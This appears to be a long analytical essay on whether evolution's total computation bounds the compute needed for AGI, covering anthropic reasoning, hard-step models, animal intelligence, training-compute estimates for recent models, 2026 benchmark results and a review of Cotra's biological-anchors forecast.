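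Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as the members of all civilisations. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers like us exist.

Suppose the universe has a million planets with life, and we start out thinking two theories are equally likely. Under the easy theory, 100,000 of those planets produce a civilisation, and under the hard theory only one does. All civilisations are the same size.

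Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), finding ourselves on a planet with a civilisation doesn't favour the easy world or the hard one, because every observer in both worlds would find the same. The odds stay at 50:50. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the easy world becomes 100,000 times as likely as the hard one, because it contains 100,000 times as many observers.

SIA would therefore nearly remove the threat to the evolution anchor. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that their one-in-10^1000 theory is false, even if all other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable as the theory that intelligence evolves easily. But SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence usually arose quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and others might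 have colonised the Earth first. Intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

But SIA has the strange consequence that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. It seems unwise to base an upper bound on a rule that can outweigh almost any evidence. Under SSA, we have to look for evidence in the parts of evolutionary history that our existence did not guarantee.

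### What the timing of evolution reveals

Carter noticed that humans appeared after a large fraction of the Earth's habitable period had passed. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared earlier. He saw no reason for the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to match the time a planet stays habitable, so he concluded that it is probably far longer and that most planets stop being habitable before intelligence evolves.

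On this view, evolution had to pass several "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is essential for intelligent observers but unlikely to happen in the time available.

Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's example of how such steps would look afterwards. People have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only from people who open all five in time. For them, the two easiest locks take about as long as usual, but the other three take roughly equal times, often about a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would show much the same time. The dates of past steps therefore can't show how hard each one was.

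The dates can limit the number of hard steps, however. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n, so a planet that needs many of them will usually finish close to the deadline. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it evolves at least this early is 0.8^n:

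| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

This is good evidence against a history with hundreds of lucky breaks, but it is compatible with a few steps of any difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because two in such a short time would be a remarkable coincidence.

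Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question Carter's whole model in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex cells, then animals, then people. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds delays such as the long time oxygen took to build up in the atmosphere after microbes began producing it. The delays reduce his estimate from between three and six hard steps to two or three. His main candidates are the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen and the origin of complex cells. Both came long before the first neuron, and AI developers don't have to repeat either. Luck in those steps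 would make civilisations rare without making Cotra's figure too low.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, so cases where something similar evolved separately in other animals are useful evidence even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature, also an ancestor of nematodes, with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. The last ancestor we share with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The last ancestor we share with elephants lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test,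 a test of self-recognition.

These cases are strong evidence against a hard step between the wormlike ancestor and abilities of this kind. As Watson notes, if a step is so unlikely that most planets never pass it, passing it twice on one planet would be extraordinary. The evidence also covers most of the 600 million years in Cotra's calculation.

Shulman lists three possibilities that remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such a worm. The worm may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, which all its descendants inherited. Or there may have been a hard step between the intelligence of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus and that of a human.

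Eyes show how luck in a shared ancestor could go unnoticed. Many lineages evolved eyes of very different designs, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of early neurons could have been just as important for intelligence and much harder to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once, so we can't infer from crows and octopuses that the first ones were easy to evolve.

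These animals also don't show that evolving from their level of intelligence to ours was easy. Crows and octopuses may think in ways that don't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any person without being close to general intelligence. No other living species has human-level abilities, but this is only weak evidence that they are hard to evolve. The first species to acquire them may prevent others from evolving them, and humans have taken over the niche for tool-using animals.

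### The case for a lucky step late in human evolution

Vanessa Kosoy takes the possibility of a late hard step seriously in *Computation complexity of AGI design*. She conjectures that the computation needed to find an intelligent program grows so quickly with the program's intelligence that designing AGI from scratch may be infeasible. Evolution also had limited computing resources, so she thinks it succeeded only through extraordinary luck. Such luck occurs somewhere in an infinite universe, and anyone who wonders about it must live where it occurred.

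Erdil objects that apes became humans far too quickly for the change to have been a hard step, since hard steps should be spread roughly evenly over the Earth's history.

Kosoy answers by dividing intelligence into an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part, which can appear only by luck. At first, the easy part works with a crude substitute for the hard part. Then the hard part appears in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and selection rapidly adapts the easy part to it. On this account, most of the fast change from ape to human came after the lucky step and needed no further luck.

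The timing makes a late hard step less likely, but it hardly excludes one. If our ancestors acquired some necessary trait just before the step, the step had very little time to happen. Kosoy's best candidate for such a trait is hands, which she dates to about 100 million years ago. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the chance that a particular wait would be 100 million years or less is about 9 percent. If the step could happen only once great apes existed, it took no more than about 10 million years, and the chance of so short a wait is about 1 percent.

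Kosoy's argument that AGI is so hard to find is weaker. Commenters on the post point out that computers cannot solve some problems perfectly in any reasonable time, such as finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities, but can solve them well enough with simple shortcuts. Human intelligence is far from perfect, so it may not need a perfect solution. Kosoy replies that she is more confident that there was a hard step somewhere than that it came between chimpanzees and humans. She later called her treatment of selection effects badly oversimplified.

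If Kosoy is right, another search would need far more compute than evolution used. But every human brain would still contain the part that was hard to find, so she expects superhuman intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The compute needed to run a brain would then be more relevant than the compute needed to repeat evolution, though only for developers who could work out what to copy.

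### How much to add to the evolution anchor

Even if evolution was lucky, developers may not need to simulate all the planets where it failed. Ahuja and Schmidt quote John Schulman's comment that running many searches in parallel and selecting one is much less useful than running a single search for longer.

For example, suppose two locks each take 1,000 hours on average to open by trial and error, and the second can be reached only through the first. One person has about a one in two million chance of opening both within an hour, so about two million people would have to try for an hour each to expect one success. One person who kept going would need about 2,000 hours, because the first lock stays open while they work on the second.

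Erdil uses this idea to estimate a correction. He takes the rarity of civilisations from Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) describes. "Grabby" civilisations are ones that expand through space. In the model they start roughly a billion light-years apart, and a region of that size contains about 1e20 planets. The chance that a given planet produces one in about 10 billion years is therefore about 1e-20. If there are N hard steps, the chance grows as the Nth power of the time available, so making success likely takes:

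extra time = (1e20)^(1/N) = 10^(20/N)

Assuming that compute rises in proportion to time, this gives the following corrections to Cotra's 1e41 FLOP:

| Hard steps | Orders of magnitude to add | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1e61 FLOP |
| 2 | 10 | 1e51 FLOP |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5e47 FLOP |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2e44 FLOP |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5e42 FLOP |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to 12. They give Erdil's correction as at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to at most 1e47 FLOP. That correction roughly matches the low end of Hanson's range, though exactly three steps would give a slightly larger one. They add that evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago, so no correction is needed if the abilities relevant to general intelligence all developed in the last 10 million years,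 as Erdil believes. Kosoy's model is the exception, since it puts a hard step within or close to those 10 million years.

The limit of six orders of magnitude is unreliable because the formula assumes that the steps are about equally hard. If nine of ten steps each had a one-in-ten chance of happening in the time available, and the tenth had a chance of one in 1e11, the combined chance would still be roughly 1e-20. The formula would allow 100 times as long for the search, which would make the nine steps likely but leave the tenth with a chance of only one in a billion. The timing of evolution on Earth could not reveal such a step, just as the time taken to open a very hard lock before a deadline doesn't reveal how hard the lock was.

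*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* uses the term "try-once" for steps that either succeed at the first attempt or never do. More time does not help with these steps. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible example, in which the first kind of nervous system to evolve fills all available niches and prevents a better kind from appearing. Developers simulating evolution could deal with this more easily than nature can, by saving the simulation just before that point and restarting it with a different design.

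On the other hand, Erdil's 1e-20 covers every step from a lifeless planet to a civilisation that expands through space. The anchor needs a correction only if luck helped produce the first nervous systems or something after them.

Evolution's total compute is therefore an upper bound only if the part of the search that developers must repeat did not depend on great luck. The evidence from crows and octopuses makes this fairly likely for the long period between the first simple brains and clever animals. It remains an assumption for the first neurons and the step to human intelligence. An allowance of six orders of magnitude is reasonable if the luck was spread across several steps, but the evidence does not guarantee that it is enough. Cotra's argument from the size of a 1e41 FLOP training run does not depend on evolution's luck.

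## What trained AI systems show

AI developers have already used far more computation than one childhood and far less than evolution, so the systems they have built are a partial test of both anchors. For a language model, the total is easy to estimate if the developer publishes two numbers. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

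6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3e23 FLOP

Many developers no longer publish how much compute they used to train their models. Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and the length of the training run or, if those are also secret, from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried the second method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This error is small compared with the differences between the anchors. The table uses Epoch's estimates for every model except GPT-3.

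| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime anchor (1e24) | Orders of magnitude below 1e41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 21 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 | 64 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 (speculative) | 150 | 14.8 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 460 | 14.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 500 | 14.3 |

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, though developers have probably carried out larger ones since. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained 1e15 FLOP/s for 100 days, the total would be about 9e26 FLOP. The speed and duration are guesses, but even ten times that total would be 13 orders of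 magnitude below the evolution anchor.

Grok 4's total is also five times the top of the range that Carlsmith's figures give for a lifetime. A brain would have to run at 5e17 FLOP/s to do that much computing in a childhood. If 1e24 FLOP were enough for AGI with the methods developers use, they would probably have built it by 2023. Cotra used the same reasoning in 2020 to rule out anything below 1e23 FLOP, and the limit has risen since. The absence of AGI at these scales is decent evidence that developers don't have a design that learns as well as a newborn's brain, though the lifetime anchor could still hold for developers who had one.

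Nobody will test the evolution anchor in the same way soon. According to Epoch, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to get from Grok 4's training compute to 1e41 FLOP, and developers would run out of money first. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output.

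Some trained models, however, run on far less compute than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. GPT-3 performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so at human reading speed, about three tokens a second, it needs about 1e12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of that estimate. Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, needs a little over twice as much as GPT-3. The brain's running compute is therefore not a lower bound for what these models can do. Newer systems may use much more compute, because they often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

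Cotra thought that, if her framework was right, the models of 2020 should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with the evidence. But GPT-3 and a mouse are hard to place on one scale of ability, whether or not their sizes are comparable, because GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but couldn't find food or avoid predators.

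### What the strongest systems of 2026 can do

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports lower scores on tests closer to office work, with 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating workflows with many steps.

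Astra's most disputed result is on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning by putting a model in a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. Astra scored 99.9 percent in one setup and 62.7 percent in another. Both setups used the same model, as Business Standard explains, but the first let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the second deleted that reasoning after every move.

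The lower score is better for comparing Astra with rival models, which could not use the same setup. The higher one seems fairer for comparing it with people, who also remember what they have just tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in this setup Astra needed about half as many actions per level as human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that solving it does not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

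AI systems do much worse on entire paid projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test that uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later met it on 15.8 percent, about twice the rate of the company's Opus 4.8.

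In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its staff's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Whether any of these systems is AGI depends partly on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch and said people may look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's creation. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also calls Astra AGI, though Tom's Hardware notes that he had already declared AGI achieved in March. OpenAI's chief scientist,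 Jakub Pachocki, was more reserved and wrote that AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour.

If AGI means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, the results on paid work are good evidence that no system had reached it by November 2026. A system that could do most of a skilled person's job would not fail five freelance projects in six, as Fable 5 did. The success rate is rising quickly, but the newer models in Epoch's test also fell short.

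Astra's results bear on one of Cotra's arguments. She calculated that a model able to learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours would take about 2e25 FLOP to train, more than anyone had used to train a model by 2020. Developers passed that amount around the time of GPT-4, and by 2026 a model could learn the simple games of ARC-AGI-3. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra can also finish the puzzle game *Portal* in a few hours, though *Portal* dates from 2007 and Astra's training text probably included plenty of advice on how to play it. The outcome fits Cotra's guess that the obstacle was scale, but it only weakly supports her number, because methods changed a great deal in the meantime.

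### Why a child needs so much less text

A person would need about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, and later models use far more. Epoch's estimate that training Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8e25 FLOP implies about 16 trillion tokens, which would take more than 50 times as long to read. A child hears at most about a hundred million words while growing up. At three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-3 trained on about 2,000 times that many words, and Llama on more than 100,000 times as many.

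Counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. On Moravec's figures, each retina sends the brain about ten million signals a second, or roughly 4e15 over 20 years of waking life. That is about 250 times the number of tokens in Llama's training. But much of this visual input is repetition, since most things look the same from one moment to the next, and people born blind learn to speak and reason well without it. So the difference in data between Llama and people is real, even if comparing word counts exaggerates it.

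The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests whether language models need far more words than a child hears. Entrants train a model on no more than 100 million words. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mainly cover grammar and the understanding of short texts. A network can therefore learn a good deal about language from a child's quantity of text, without the genes that prepare a child to learn it. But no model trained on so little text has matched GPT-4's abilities, let alone Astra's.

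In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, which limited the amount of training text, entries that used more training compute tended to do better. This suggests that data and computation can partly replace each other, and the brain seems to use them in very different proportions than language models do. If a childhood takes 1e24 FLOP and includes 1e8 words, the brain performs 1e16 FLOP for each word it hears. GPT-3's training took about 1.4e12 FLOP per word. The comparison is loose, since most of the computation in a child's brain serves purposes other than language, but a difference of several thousand times is large enough to matter. Children may need less text partly because their brains do far more computation on each word.

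People also continue to learn after their education ends. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns during a task has to fit in its notes or in the text it is processing. Astra's score dropped when it lost its earlier reasoning, which shows how much it relies on that text. This kind of learning is quick and apparently good enough to beat most people in ARC-AGI-3's small worlds, but a job that takes months to learn is a harder test. The difference could explain why a model that masters new puzzles so easily still falls short as an employee, though no experiment has shown that it does.

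### Whether pretraining stands in for evolution

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Zador argued that a network's training has to accomplish what both evolution and learning do for a brain. If he is right, childhood may be the wrong comparison for pretraining.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn by trial and error. In his view, pretraining both fills the model with facts and develops general methods for picking up patterns and solving problems. He would like to keep the methods and discard most of the facts, and guessed that about a billion parameters might be enough for what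 remains. That is close to the number of bytes in the human genome, but probably by coincidence, because his guess came from experience with small models.

In a 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. He thinks that what a model learns from the text in its context window falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

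If they are right, models need so much data because much of it replaces what a child inherits. Their view also suggests that developers can get a usable substitute for evolution's work with about 1e26 FLOP, 15 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate of what evolution used.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, disagrees. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view, it has no real goal, so nothing in its experience can show that it was wrong. He doubts that imitation is a good base for learning from experience, and points out that animals learn without being shown the correct answer. He thinks that anyone who understood how a squirrel's mind works would be most of the way to understanding a human one, and Zador has a similar view of mice.

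Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. People learn mathematics and programming from few examples and make fewer strange mistakes than models do. Evolution could explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved specifically to learn them. Sutskever therefore suspects that the brain has a better general method of learning. He also raised the possibility that neurons do more computing than researchers assume, which would make them harder to match.

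Sutskever's objection is the stronger of the two because it includes an account of what pretraining fails to supply. If people's advantage came from inherited knowledge, it should be greatest at ancient skills and small at new ones. But it remains large for algebra, which suggests that evolution mainly gave people a way of learning. Developers might find an equally good one without much compute, as Byrnes expects, but more pretraining of the same kind would not necessarily produce it.

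Sutton's objection has held up less well, at least in its strongest form. Companies now take pretrained models and train them further on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as passing a program's tests, and these systems can handle environments that nobody described to them in advance. Imitation was evidently a usable base for some learning from experience. It is still unclear whether it is a good enough base for months of learning on the job.

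### What human text contributes

Language models do not show that general intelligence takes little computation to find, because they learn from text written by people with evolved brains, and evolution had no such examples. When a model learns to continue a proof or an argument, it learns from the writing of people who could already reason, so training only has to find weights that produce similar text.

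The training text also contains the results of thousands of years of trial and error, which a model learns without repeating that work. And evolved brains designed the networks, the training methods and the chips. So 5e26 FLOP measures only the last part of a much longer process, just as the compute of one childhood does.

A cleaner test would leave out human data. AlphaGo Zero did this, learning Go entirely by playing against itself. But its programmers gave it the exact rules, every game had a clear winner, and Go is a very small part of what people can do. Nobody has started with random networks in a simulated world, given them no human text, and ended up with anything that could hold a conversation. Until someone does, or makes a serious attempt and fails, trained systems will provide little evidence of how much computation evolution's search needed.

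Developers already have the text people have written, so an upper bound on the compute needed for AGI doesn't have to include the computation that went into producing it. The important doubt is whether the text contains enough information. People record their conclusions much more fully than the months of practice behind them, and some skills hardly appear in writing. Where people have left few records, developers may need to do more of the searching themselves. AI systems' low success rate on freelance design and animation work is consistent with this, although many other things could explain it.

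### How better algorithms lower the requirement

The compute needed to train an AI system to a given level keeps falling, while the number of neurons in the human brain stays the same. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six well-known image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each took to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and on average the requirement halved every 16 months.

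The fall has been faster for language models. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the compute needed to develop a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, compute requirements would have fallen by a factor of 243 between 2020 and 2025. All of Cotra's estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, so the table divides each by 243. For the lifetime estimate, it uses a thousand times the computation of one childhood, her median before she raised it further because no company had yet built transformative AI.

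| Anchor | Cotra's median, 2020 algorithms | Adjusted to 2025 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e27 FLOP | 4e24 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 4e28 FLOP |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 4e35 FLOP |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 4e38 FLOP |

Training Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as the adjusted lifetime figure. Since Grok 4 isn't AGI, even Cotra's much enlarged version of the lifetime anchor now looks too low. The adjusted short-horizon figure is about 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model will pass that level around 2027. The remaining figures are still far above current training runs.

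These adjustments are rough. A company only benefits from better methods if it knows about them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked improvements that other companies had found. If so, dividing by 243 overstates how much Grok 4 gained from better methods. It is also unclear whether a saving measured on tasks that AI can already do applies equally to tasks it can't. The adjustment makes sense for the evolution anchor only if we treat 1e41 FLOP as the size of one training run, as Cotra partly does, because faster training of language models does not make it easier to simulate animals such as worms.

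An upper bound stays valid despite progress of this kind. If 1e41 FLOP was enough in 2020, it is still enough, because developers can always use the older methods. But a best guess of the compute AGI will actually take goes out of date within a few years unless someone adjusts it for that progress. Neuron counts don't help with that adjustment, and neither would better measurements of synapses or firing rates.

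### How Cotra's forecast fared

Faster algorithmic progress is also the main reason Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumptions with later data, which John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch's figures and companies' plans. She assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. In Crox's data it grows 10.7-fold a year, which combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold improvement in algorithms.

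Cotra was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Measured in orders of magnitude, that assumption accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error in her growth rate. She based it mainly on the study by Hernandez and Brown, but assumed somewhat slower progress than they had found because transformative AI might be harder to improve than performance on a narrow test. Later research suggested that progress was instead much faster on the hardest tasks, and that it had been slow on image recognition because researchers had already found the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

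The date when effective compute reaches her medium-horizon anchor depends heavily on the growth rate. The anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Starting from 2020, effective compute would reach it by about 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and by early 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Crox got a similar result by putting the newer figures into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's, which moved Davidson's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

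The retrospective argues that the strange anchors hardly mattered to the forecast. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a forecast based only on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same date. For the same reason, the retrospective's conclusions still hold even though it mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's actual figure of 1e41.

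Critics of the method find this defence unconvincing. They argue that one of its estimates, based on the total computation of all the world's nematodes, has no bearing on how people will build AGI. The same procedure produced the middle estimates, and an opposite error in another estimate does not make them more reliable. Critics add that a forecast that was about 20 years too late did not succeed just because someone can fix it afterwards by changing one number. This second complaint is a bit harsh, because Cotra stated her assumptions clearly enough for others to find the wrong one, which few forecasters do. The first is fair, and it is a version of Yudkowsky's objection to using biology at all.

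They also disagree about whether a new method has already disrupted the trend, as Yudkowsky predicted one would. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs. Critics say a forecast based on training compute could not have anticipated this kind of change. According to the retrospective, the method did change the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but the effect is too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Either way, training compute now determines less of a system's ability than it did in 2020.

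The retrospective goes too far in ruling out the short-horizon anchor, which assumes a horizon of seconds. It argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge whether a small change has improved a model during training, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Systems that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now work on software for hours. If anything, this suggests that skills learned from short examples carry over to longer work better than she feared. The short-horizon anchor will be hard to defend if developers pass its adjusted compute figure, around 2027, and still have not built transformative AI.

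Cotra's forecast combined growth rates with estimates of how much compute AGI needs. So far, events have tested only the growth rates, which can be compared with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Until someone builds AGI, events can only show that her compute estimates are too low, as larger training runs fall short. Crox's date of 2030 depends on the same estimates. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would reach it about three years later.
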